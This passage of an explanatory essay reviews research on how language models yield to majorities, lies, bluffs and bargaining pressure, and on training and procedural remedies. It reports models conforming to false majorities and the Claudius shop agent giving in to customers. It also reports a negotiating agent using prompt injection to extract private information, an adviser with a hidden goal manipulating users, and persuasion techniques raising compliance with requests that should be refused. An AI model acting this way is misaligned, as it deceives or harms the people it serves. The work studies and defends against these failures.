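With *p* at 90% and *q* at 80%, a judge who faces three opponents and has two supporters is right 69% of the time and should hold out. A judge with four opponents and one supporter is right only 12% of the time and should switch. Even a judge who is 99.9% sure would have only about even odds of being right if five such peers disagreed.

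The calculation depends on the peers being independent, which copies of one model are not. If all five tend to make the same mistake, their agreement may provide little more evidence than one opinion, and a model that counts them as five will conform too much. When five peers contradict a clear passage, something has probably led them all to the wrong answer, as the experimenter had done here and in Asch's experiment.

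Ko and colleagues tested three further influences. To test the first, which they call perceived expertise, they replaced the hostile peers with more capable models, whose false arguments were presumably better. On hard exam questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 39.1% with no hostile peers, 29.9% against three copies of itself, and 22.6% against three copies of the larger Qwen2.5 14B. It scored 25.2% against GPT-4o, higher than against Qwen2.5 14B, perhaps because models are more easily persuaded by the style of argument of their own family. The peers were given no titles, so this experiment tested the quality of arguments, whereas the physician's one-line endorsement tested rank alone.

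In the test of message length, a single hostile peer wrote anything from one sentence to three paragraphs. The longest messages lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy by about 10 points on the race questions in the table (from 91.4% to 81.2%), but by no more than 1.7 points on the exam questions. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell by about 3 points on the same race questions. A second opponent writing a single sentence lowered the 14B model's accuracy by 18 points, so Ko and colleagues overstate the effect for that model when they suggest that one long-winded peer can do as much harm as a larger group. Longer messages also contained more arguments, so length may not have been the cause of the drops.

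Rhetorical style mattered least. When three hostile peers stressed their credibility, their logic or the emotions at stake, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by up to 7 points more than with neutral wording on questions where the right answer was "unknown" because the passage left the matter open. Style had no effect where the passage gave the answer. On the exam questions, appeals to credibility and logic did the most harm, broadly in line with the forum replies. Style didn't lower Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy, which was sometimes slightly higher when its opponents used these appeals.

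The result for o4-mini suggests that reasoning before answering only partly protects a model against a majority. Other forms of social pressure also affect models that reason. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2026) found that classic social-influence techniques made Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash more likely to comply with requests they should refuse, raising the compliance rate from 35.3% to 51.3%.

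### Majorities and current models

The newest models follow majorities too, but only towards some answers. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. They replaced Asch's line comparisons with ten sentences, each missing a word, such as "the ______ destruction of the rainforest proceeded as scheduled".

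Each model first filled each blank 100 times to show which words it preferred and how strongly. GPT-6 Luna's favourite for the rainforest was "relentless". Each model then chose between its favourite and another word, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. Asking the same question 100 times in each situation shows how far the group moves a model's probabilities.

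With ten other participants, the share of answers that matched the group rose by these amounts on average:

| The group's word | Rise |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often used itself | 49 points |
| A new word close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| A new word partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| A new word with a very different meaning | 0 points |

For words the models already used, the rise ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. No model moved by more than 2 points when one of the two words had a very different meaning from the model's favourite.

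Most of this conformity did no harm, because switching between two good words is not a mistake. The nearest equivalent to Asch's obviously wrong line is the word with a very different meaning. The models almost never went along with the majority on that word, while Asch's participants went along with the wrong answer more than a third of the time. This is only weak evidence that the models are harder to sway, because no people took the word test, and the models read a list of answers while Asch's participants faced a room full of people.

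Rajasekaran and Vasileiou find it surprising that ten participants had hardly more influence than five. Asch's results also levelled off, at about three opponents. However, one participant using a word was enough to move the models 22 points towards it, while a single opponent barely affected Asch's subjects. The difference may come from the task, since Asch's subjects had no doubt about the lines and the models were choosing between words they found almost equally good.

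Other work also suggests that uncertainty matters. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reviews earlier studies and describes conformity to majorities as a robust finding in models. It adds that larger models conform less but remain vulnerable near the limits of their knowledge. An ally helped Asch's participants resist the majority, but studies of whether one helps models have had mixed results. In one of these studies, even a peer with a different wrong answer reduced conformity.

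Rajasekaran and Vasileiou propose that someone who can't get a model to accept an answer far from its own could lead it there through small, plausible steps, each with a few supposed supporters. They did not test this. For example, a planning officer's model that would reject "the mast is dangerous" might accept that the mast's safety is "well established", then "generally accepted", then "still under discussion", if five other reviewers appeared to agree with each step.

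## Lies, bluffs and hard bargaining

A resident who writes to a planning officer may lie, and a phone company may threaten to drop its plans unless the officer accepts its terms. The officer could avoid falling for lies by believing nobody, but would then wrong every honest applicant. A researcher comparing people with models therefore has to count both how often each believes a lie and how often each rejects an honest claim.

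### Truths believed and lies caught

Psychologists use the term "truth bias" for the tendency to judge statements honest more often than they are. For *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgements from people and from models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People were right 50% to 53% of the time, close to chance, and judged 59% to 64% of the statements truthful. The models judged 67% to 99% of the statements truthful.

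A judge can have a large truth bias and still match people's accuracy. In one condition of that study, GPT-3.5 recognised 99.75% of the truths and 1.05% of the lies, and its overall accuracy was about 51%. If *t* is the share of statements that are honest, then

accuracy = *t* × (share of truths believed) + (1 − *t*) × (share of lies caught).

A single accuracy figure therefore depends on how many liars the experimenter includes, and a researcher has to report the two shares separately.

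Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, did this for eight models. Each model judged 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, under three prompts. The neutral prompt asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. Another warned that the text might be deceptive, and the last stated that half the texts were. These are the results for two of the models:

| Model and prompt | Truths believed | Lies caught | Accuracy | *d*′ |
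|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024), neutral | 92% | 33% | 62.5% | 0.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, warning | 74% | 43% | 58.5% | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, told half are fake | 61% | 50% | 55.5% | 0.28 |
| o3 (2025), neutral | 75% | 59% | 67.0% | 0.90 |
| o3, warning | 74% | 75% | 74.5% | 1.32 |
| o3, told half are fake | 74% | 60% | 67.0% | 0.90 |

The last column, calculated from the other figures, measures how well a judge tells lies from truths. Suppose that every statement arouses some amount of suspicion, and that the judge calls it a lie when the suspicion passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more lies but also condemns more honest people. Detection improves only if lies arouse more suspicion than truths do, and the usual measure of that difference is

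*d*′ = *z*(share of lies caught) − *z*(share of truths called lies),

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Somebody who guesses has a *d*′ of 0, however trusting or suspicious they are.

The warnings made Claude 3.5 Haiku catch more lies, 50% instead of 33%, but it became worse at telling lies from truths. An official who saw only the share of lies caught would think the warnings had helped. With 100 truths and 100 lies per prompt, the margin of error on *d*′ is roughly ±0.4, so Haiku's decline is probably real, while o3's improvement under the warning could be chance.

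Which model is the better judge also depends on how common lying is. If nine applicants in ten are honest, Haiku with the neutral prompt would be right about 86% of the time and o3 with the warning about 74%, although o3 catches more than twice as many lies.

On average, the models that reason before answering judged 59% of the reviews truthful, about the same as people, while the other models judged 71% truthful. But this did not hold for every developer. With the neutral prompt, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 judged 92.5% of the reviews truthful, and its non-reasoning model V3 judged 60% truthful. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 52.5% and 54%.

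Barkett and colleagues did not test people, but Markowitz and Hancock drew on the same collection of reviews. Their human figures are therefore a closer match than most figures taken from other studies, and o3's 74.5% is well above them. However, the collection dates from 2011, so o3's training text may have included the reviews, possibly with labels showing which were fake.

### Suspicion that comes from the setting

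The same model can be too trusting in one setting and too suspicious in another. For *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, played various characters and judged whether people in recordings were lying. When people described their feelings about friends, the model judged 71.7% of the statements truthful and was right 57.7% of the time, its best result. When an interviewer questioned people about cheating, the model judged more than three quarters of them to be lying.

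*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the 12 studies, probably one of the cheating interrogations, the model caught 85.8% of the lies but also called 80.5% of the honest people liars. This gives a *d*′ of about 0.2, meaning the model could barely tell lies from truths. The interrogation seems to have made it more willing to call people liars while giving it little information about who was lying.

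A suspicious judge is least accurate when most people are honest. In earlier studies, people judged this kind of interview correctly more than 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash was correct 15.9% of the time with a natural mix of liars and honest interviewees. This is reasonable evidence that the model was worse than people at the task, but it was a small model even in 2024.

Programs trained only to detect lies do better than untrained people. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, cite a review in which such programs averaged 74.4% accuracy. They then compared how well people and Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, could rewrite personal accounts to reverse such a program's verdict without changing the meaning. Each had up to ten attempts and saw the program's confidence after each one.

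Llama made about nine in ten lies pass as truths, while people managed about half. People were much better at making a true account look false, which Llama nearly always failed to do. Llama seems to have made its texts sound generally truthful, while people used particular signs of lying. After Llama's rewriting, the program called nearly everything true, but it still tended to rate the truths above the disguised lies, so a different threshold would have caught some of the lies.

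This experiment gives a planning officer a reason not to trust a letter just because it sounds honest, since a liar can ask a language model to improve the wording. But it compared deceivers and used a program as the judge, so it doesn't show whether human readers would have believed the rewritten lies.

### What resisting a bluff means

The cost of suspicion is easy to calculate in poker. Suppose the pot holds *P* and a player bets *B* in the last round. The opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. Assume a bluffer always loses when called and an honest bettor always wins.

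A bluff wins *P* if the opponent folds and loses *B* if the opponent calls. If the opponent calls a share *c* of the time, the bluffer's average profit is (1 − *c*)*P* − *cB*, which is zero when

*c* = *P*/(*P* + *B*).

The caller risks *B* to win the pot and the bluffer's bet, *P* + *B*. If a share *b* of bets are bluffs, calling earns *b*(*P* + *B*) − (1 − *b*)*B* on average, which is zero when

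*b* = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*).

With a pot of 100 and a bet of 100, the caller should call half the time and the bettor should bluff in a third of bets. A caller who follows this strategy perfectly still folds to half of all bluffs. A caller who wanted never to fold to a bluff would have to call every bet. The opponent would soon bet only with good hands and take 100 from the caller each time.

These shares suit opponents who look for a pattern to exploit. Against an opponent with known habits, the caller should depart from these shares. If only a fifth of the opponent's bets are bluffs, calling loses 40 on average, so the caller should fold every time, even though every bluff then succeeds. If half are bluffs, calling earns 50. The number of bluffs a player falls for is therefore a poor measure of susceptibility unless we also know how often the player calls honest bets.

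### Poker, Werewolf and Mafia

In February 2026, Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle added poker and Werewolf to Game Arena, where models compete against each other. Kelly's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a tournament in two-player Texas hold'em before the final took place. Professional poker players commented on the games but didn't play in them. The winner's record would not show that a model is harder to bluff than a person, because a player can win by betting well while calling badly.

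In Werewolf, a few players, the werewolves, secretly work together to eliminate one of the others, the villagers, each night. By day, everyone debates and votes on whom to expel. To judge well, a villager must doubt the werewolves while still trusting the other villagers. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (both from late 2025) had the highest ratings in Game Arena's version, again without human opponents. Kelly notes that the two models could spot players whose votes contradicted their claims.

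In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), models judged every statement in 100 games of Werewolf. The werewolves won 70 games and the villagers 10. Players suspected werewolves slightly more than ordinary villagers (53% against 48% on average), but they suspected the doctor, a villager who protects others at night, even more (61%). The doctor has a good reason to withhold information, but doing so seems to have looked much like lying.

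About 71% to 73% of the statements that players flagged as deceptive were deceptive, but so were 69.4% of all statements, by the speakers' own account. A player who flagged every statement would therefore have been right almost as often, and would have beaten the models' overall accuracy of 52%. These figures warrant caution because the paper reports 7,320 statements in its summary but 324 in its results. Agarwal and colleagues also describe *The Traitors*, an earlier game among models in which GPT-4 (2023) lied well but was easily deceived. Neither game compared the models with human players.

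One of these comparisons included human players, but people and models played in separate games. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 28 human games of Mafia, which is much like Werewolf, with 35 later games between copies of GPT-4o (2024). Another model, GPT-4-Turbo, read the transcripts and tried to name the two secret mafia members. It found at least one in 52% of the model transcripts and 59% of the human ones.

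Kao and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that models deceive better than people. The margin of error on that seven-point gap would be about ±14 points even if every transcript were independent, and many of the transcripts were successive portions of the same games. The average model game also ran to nearly 30,000 words, compared with about 430 for the average human game. The judge was a model in both cases, so the study can't show whether people or models are easier to deceive.

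### Anthropic's shop

In bargaining, a customer can try sympathy, flattery, insistence and bluff one after another. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office and instructed it to make a profit. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose stock, set prices and talked to customers, who were mostly company employees.

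Customers talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of crisps and even a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius praised the point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. However, it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions.

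The shop also lost money for reasons other than persuasion. Claudius priced metal cubes below cost without checking what they cost, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests.

Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a version in which the shopkeeping agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had better tools, new instructions and another agent, Seymour Cash, as its manager. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, partly replacing them. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

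Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a rule that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered. It doubts that the manager helped, since the manager was built on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Customers had also grown tired of haggling, which may have contributed.

Employees also influenced Claudius during a vote on the manager's name. One claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. This is a worrying mistake for any system that might count votes. Claudius was wrong about a fact here, rather than too generous, as it was when it gave away a cube.

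Anthropic judges that Claudius did worse than one would expect of a human manager, but no human ran the shop with the same customers. The employees knew they were testing a model, and many tried to make it misbehave. They would probably have hesitated to press a colleague for a free tungsten cube, so a human manager might have given away less stock simply because fewer people asked for it.

### When to give way

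Giving way in a negotiation is often sensible. Suppose a deal on the present terms is worth *S* to a seller, and the buyer threatens to leave unless the seller makes a concession that costs *C*. If the threat is a bluff with probability *b*, refusing is worth *bS* on average and conceding is worth *S* − *C*. The seller should refuse only when

*b* > 1 − *C*/*S*.

Suppose a deal is worth $100 to a seller, and the buyer threatens to walk away unless the seller gives up $20. The seller should refuse only if the threat is more than 80% likely to be a bluff. If the buyer demands $80, the seller should refuse if the chance of a bluff is more than 20%. A seller who gives in to every threat never loses a deal but also concedes to every bluff, which is costly when the demands are large.

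Models readily agree to deals. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and 98.9% ended in agreement. This rate could reflect good judgement if nearly every deal was worth accepting.

Language models also seem to be more agreeable negotiators than people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) put people, language models and programs that calculate with probabilities into the same trading game. The probability-based programs often refused offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models accepted most offers. The total gains could still look similar, so a researcher who compared only results might miss these differences.

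*Talking terms*, a study of bargaining between suppliers and retailers, also found that models were more inclined to agree than people had been in an earlier experiment. Agreement increased the total gains, but the two sides could end up sharing them less equally. When suppliers deceived the models about their costs, the suppliers did better and the retailers worse. A false claim about costs is an ordinary bluff, and human retailers might also have believed it.

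### A house worth $230,000

The most detailed comparison with people concerns the price of a house. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, used a scenario in which the seller asks for $240,000 but would accept $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Neither knows the other's limit. In an earlier experiment, people typically settled at $230,000, exactly halfway. The researchers then had each of four small OpenAI models negotiate with itself 100 times, using similar instructions. Their typical prices were:

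- $225,000 for GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (2025)
- $226,300 for o4-mini (2025)
- $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano (2025)

Two of the models gave the buyer the whole $10,000 that the parties had to divide. Several of the selling agents revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. Revealing it is a serious weakness in a negotiator, but the buyer may not have needed to persuade them of anything. Each model also played both parties, so the result can't show how it would fare against a person.

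Shah and colleagues then varied how urgently each party needed a deal and how good its alternatives were, both of which should affect the price. GPT-4.1-mini settled at the same price whether the seller was strong or weak. That price was $232,500 when the prompt included details about the house and its neighbourhood, and $225,000 when it didn't. o4-mini got a higher price for the weak seller ($235,000) than for the strong one ($226,300).

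*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini buyers generally paid more when the seller opened with a higher price, and less when they made the first offer. People show the same tendency, known as anchoring, though the paper doesn't establish which group shows it more. Smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini also sometimes made a concession and then took it back, which people rarely do.

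Pleas of hardship can also work. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Bianchi and colleagues in which tactics such as pretending to be desperate raised a negotiator's gains against models by up to 20%. Hardship stories had almost no effect on the newer models in Chun and Elkins's lending cases. The difference may be partly due to the models' ages, but the lenders also had a fixed rule to follow, which a seller does not.

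### People and agents at the same table

A direct test would have the same negotiator try the same tactics on people and on models. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) have people play a laboratory game of alternating offers against an AI opponent, but they study how the people behave.

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colours differently, and a trade needed another player's consent. In separate games, players could get advice from an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), have it comment on their own proposals, or let it act for them. Most people preferred to keep some control, and 44% liked the adviser best, compared with 19% for the agent that acted alone. But the groups' total gains rose significantly only when the agent could act alone.

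The agent's offers were good for both sides, and even players who did not use it gained 21.6% more. When people received the same offers as advice, they often changed or ignored them. Being ready to trade helped here because the game had many trades that benefited everyone. Players could only make and answer offers, so they had little chance to lie to an agent or wear it down.

AI agents that negotiate with other agents have made some expensive mistakes. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on a phone that usually sells for $1,000. The buyer's agent paid $900. In a negotiation contest that MIT Sloan describes, one of the agents that gained the most for itself used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages to make opponents reveal private information. A person would probably have recognised those instructions as improper.

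Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows what happens when one side has a weaker agent. In December 2025, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees without consulting them during the bargaining. In two of the four versions of the market, a random half of the employees had Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent and the rest had the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got about $2.68 more when selling and paid about $2.45 less when buying, which is considerable given the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

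Weaker agents lost money through their asking prices as well as by giving in. Opus asked $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby and got $65 after several agents bid for it, while Haiku asked $40 and accepted $35. The asking prices accounted for $20 of the $30 difference. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

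The employees barely noticed which agent had represented them. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus agent's results and 11 preferred their Haiku agent's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People whose agents represent them in public decisions could also fail to notice a difference, and they often have no price to compare, whereas the owner of the bike could see afterwards that another agent had sold it for $27 more.

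## Training and procedures that reduce undue influence

A planning department could train a model to withstand insistent residents by showing it conversations in which somebody argues for a wrong answer and rewarding it for keeping the right one. But the model can earn every reward by never changing its answer, without learning to tell good arguments from bad ones. If it does this, it will reject correct objections too.

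### Persuasion-balanced training

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2024 and proposed a remedy, persuasion-balanced training. They had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss trivia questions with known answers. Each model first answered alone, and then they took turns persuading and listening. The persuader wrote separate replies that relied on logic, emotion or credibility, and the listener wrote separate replies under instructions to be receptive or resistant. Each reply started a new branch, so every question produced a tree of possible conversations up to four turns long.

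The researchers scored each reply by where it led:

score = 1 if the reply's answer is right (otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies directly after it.

They then compared alternative replies at the same point in a conversation and trained the model to prefer the one with the higher score. The better reply usually resisted persuasion when the model's answer was right and accepted it when the answer was wrong. Examples of resistance were more common, so the researchers dropped some to balance the two kinds.

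They tested the result on new trivia conversations. In half of them the model started with a right answer and heard an argument for a wrong one, and in the other half the reverse. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model:

| Training | Right after a bad argument | Right after a good argument | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
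| Only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist didn't protect this model even against bad arguments, partly because in some runs it learned to refuse to answer. Balanced training raised selectivity, the gap between accepting good arguments and accepting bad ones, from about 16 points to 49. This measure counts every wrong final answer as a failure to respond properly to the argument. With balanced training, Mistral-7B's accuracy after bad arguments rose from 25.3% to 53.0%, but its accuracy after good ones fell from 65.6% to 59.2%.

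The researchers examined when a trained model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed its answer. They could predict this about 96% of the time from the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no detectable difference. Relying on these probabilities works well for trivia questions, where the answer has often appeared in the model's training data. It would help less in a dispute over who damaged a fence, where the model would probably favour whichever story sounded more ordinary.

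Most models don't weigh objections well after the usual training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. When an objection named an alternative answer, most of the versions that had been through later training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

### Later attempts

Newer work shows that balancing the examples doesn't reliably solve the problem. Ma and colleagues trained four small models from 2024 and 2025 on four sets of questions. After training against pressure alone, Llama-3.1-8B gave way 32.9 points less often on fact-checking questions, but it also corrected its errors about 50 points less often when given real evidence. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.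 Qwen3-8B resisted pressure best before training, but training meant to strengthen that resistance made it give way more often on all four sets.

Giving way under pressure and accepting evidence seem to rely on many of the same internal units in a model. On one set of questions, Ma and colleagues identified the 50 units that contributed most to each behaviour. Between 32 and 45 units, depending on the model, were on both lists. Training that weakens one behaviour can therefore easily weaken the other.

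*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) suggests that part of this overlap comes from cutting models off too early. Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions, objected with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and varied how much they could write before settling on a final answer. With 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B (2025) corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and dropped 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and dropped 13.6%. An internal signal learned from the corrections also helped predict which right answers a model would drop, but only when replies were short. Researchers who test a remedy on short replies may therefore find a worse trade-off than they would if the model had room to reason.

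Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, rewarded a model separately for resisting pressure and for following evidence. They wrote two opposing sets of evidence for each question and added an authority's opinion at three strengths. The model earned a reward for staying close to the answer it gave when it saw the same evidence without the authority's opinion. A model that keeps the same answer regardless of the evidence does badly, because the reference answer changes when the evidence does.

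This training worked against some kinds of pressure that it had not included. When the user's question suggested a wrong answer, the training cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of sycophantic answers from 71.5% to 55.0%. But it did not reduce the tendency to accept a user's framing of a problem or to take the user's side in a moral conflict, such as a dispute between neighbours. It also did not help on opinion questions when the user was emotionally invested in the answer.

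Some researchers still train models mainly to resist persuasion. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of models that process speech, built its training set from 3,750 examples of resisting a misleading user and 1,250 of accepting a correction. It defines success as abandoning fewer correct answers, so a model that rarely changes its answers would score well.

Developers' published measurements have a similar weakness. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists preliminary figures for GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, that show sycophancy falling by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. A 69% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. Anthropic included sycophancy in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6,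 but qualifies this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses. To tell whether such a model has become a better judge, a council would also need to know how often the model accepts valid corrections.

### Changing what the model sees

A council that can't retrain a model can still control what the model reads. For example, a clerk or a second model could restate each case in neutral words. This could remove compliments and emotional wording, and reduce forty letters containing the same false sentence to a single claim.

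Restating can also remove evidence. A defendant's exact words may reveal an inconsistency that a summary hides, and a summary of many letters should include the number of independent reports. The person or model writing the summary can also be swayed. Restating may help little where a fixed rule settles the case, since hardship stories hardly changed the models' decisions in Chun and Elkins's lending cases. It might help more in close cases, but that is a conjecture until someone compares decisions on original and restated files.

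There is better evidence for hiding who is speaking, which blocks deference to rank, favouritism towards the user and prejudice against a group. The models Haverals and Martin tested strongly favoured passages labelled as written by a person, but this preference disappeared without the labels. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the same reference note corrected fewer errors, by 7 to 15 points on average, when the user presented it as their own opinion. The paper on self-blinding also reports that blinding reduces bias and sycophancy.

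A speaker's identity can be useful information, though. Mammen and colleagues' model would have done much better on medical questions by deferring to a reliable physician, and hiding the physician's title would prevent that improvement. A clerk could instead check the qualification and describe the speaker as "a qualified physician" without giving a name.

Academic journals use blind review for much the same reason. Reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper can't be impressed by a famous name, but they also can't take the author's good record into account. They can sometimes guess the author from the subject and the works cited, and a model that has read the author's other work might do the same.

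### Changing when the model decides

The order in which models speak can determine how well they do as a team. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-70B, without balanced training, with the weaker 8B version. The team did well when the weaker model answered first. When the stronger model answered first, the team lost 82% of that model's initial lead, because it was then the first to face a counterargument. Balanced training cut this loss to 18%.

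An official can check whether the order of the parties affected a model's ruling by running the case twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two rulings agree, the order probably didn't decide the matter, and if they differ, a person should review the case. Reversing the order loses little information as long as each party's replies stay with the claims they answer. A model can do this because it can start a new conversation, whereas a judge who has heard the landlord first can't forget it and hear the tenant first.

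Recording an answer before discussion protects against conformity. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had to make their models answer separately at first, because otherwise the second model generally adopted the first one's answer, even when it would have answered differently alone. Discussion can still follow, so little is lost. But recording an answer doesn't stop a model from abandoning it when challenged. The untrained Llama-3.1-70B answered 73.1% of trivia questions correctly at first, and 40.1% after the user said "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

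That suggests a further rule, aimed at sheer insistence, that a model may change its answer only if someone supplies new evidence. Putting the rule in the prompt may not be enough. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, it still abandoned 7.3% of its correct answers, compared with 7.9% without that instruction. A clerk could enforce the rule by passing on only objections that contain something new.

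But an objection without evidence can still prompt a model to find its own mistake. If *a* is the model's initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it drops, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

When Qwen3-4B had room to reason, its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 71.7% after Lee's empty objection, and a strict evidence rule would have prevented that gain. But if a model that started at 90% accuracy changed its right and wrong answers at the same rates, its accuracy would fall by about 8 points. The objection may not have caused Qwen3-4B's gain, because Lee's models gave their first answers without reasoning and could reason only afterwards. If reasoning alone produced the gain, a council could let the model reason before its first answer and then apply the evidence rule with little loss of accuracy.

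Courts sometimes sequester a jury, keeping the jurors away from news and outside contact until they reach a verdict. The equivalent for a model is a new conversation that contains only the case file, with web search turned off. This keeps out planted web pages and repeated messages from a resident, but it also keeps out genuine corrections that arrive late. Neither method prevents pressure within the group, since jurors still argue with each other and other models may still outnumber the one that has to decide.

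### A second model that warns people

People who take advice from a model may need protection from it. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second model, the warden, that follows the conversation and privately warns the user about manipulation. The warden can't block messages or see the advising model's hidden reasoning, and the user can ignore its warnings.

In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, what file access to give a coding agent, which business strategy to present and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a worse fund with a high fee. The adviser was Gemini 3 Flash and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. The manipulative adviser succeeded 65.4% of the time in the half of the design without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one,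 an effect size (Cohen's *h*) of about 0.72. The reduction was smallest in the hiring task, at 19 percentage points, and was not statistically significant there.

The warden also made people distrust honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring task it often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. If avoiding a manipulated choice is worth as much as losing a good one costs, the warden helps overall only when the share of manipulative advisers is above

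8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0) ≈ 20%.

This threshold may be somewhat too high, because people who refused a justified request for file access often offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading only the file needed.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 14 scenarios with models in place of the users. Wardens reduced the manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, and even a warden no more capable than the model it protected reduced it to 13.5%. Wardens also reduced honest advisers' success rate by 14.8 percentage points, so the break-even share of manipulators was about 40%. Prompting the user model to be sceptical worked nearly as well as some wardens. The manipulators' success rate without wardens was lower than with human users, but this doesn't show that models are harder to manipulate, because the scenarios and advisers differed. When the researchers ran the four human scenarios with models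 as users, no single model predicted people's decisions well.

### How to test a remedy

A test of any of these remedies has to measure selectivity before and after the remedy is applied. Suppose a model accepts 60% of good arguments and 20% of bad ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement in selectivity, an experimenter needs roughly 600 initially right answers and 600 initially wrong ones from each version of the model. If the model is right 90% of the time, collecting 600 wrong answers takes about 6,000 questions, or fewer if the questions are harder.

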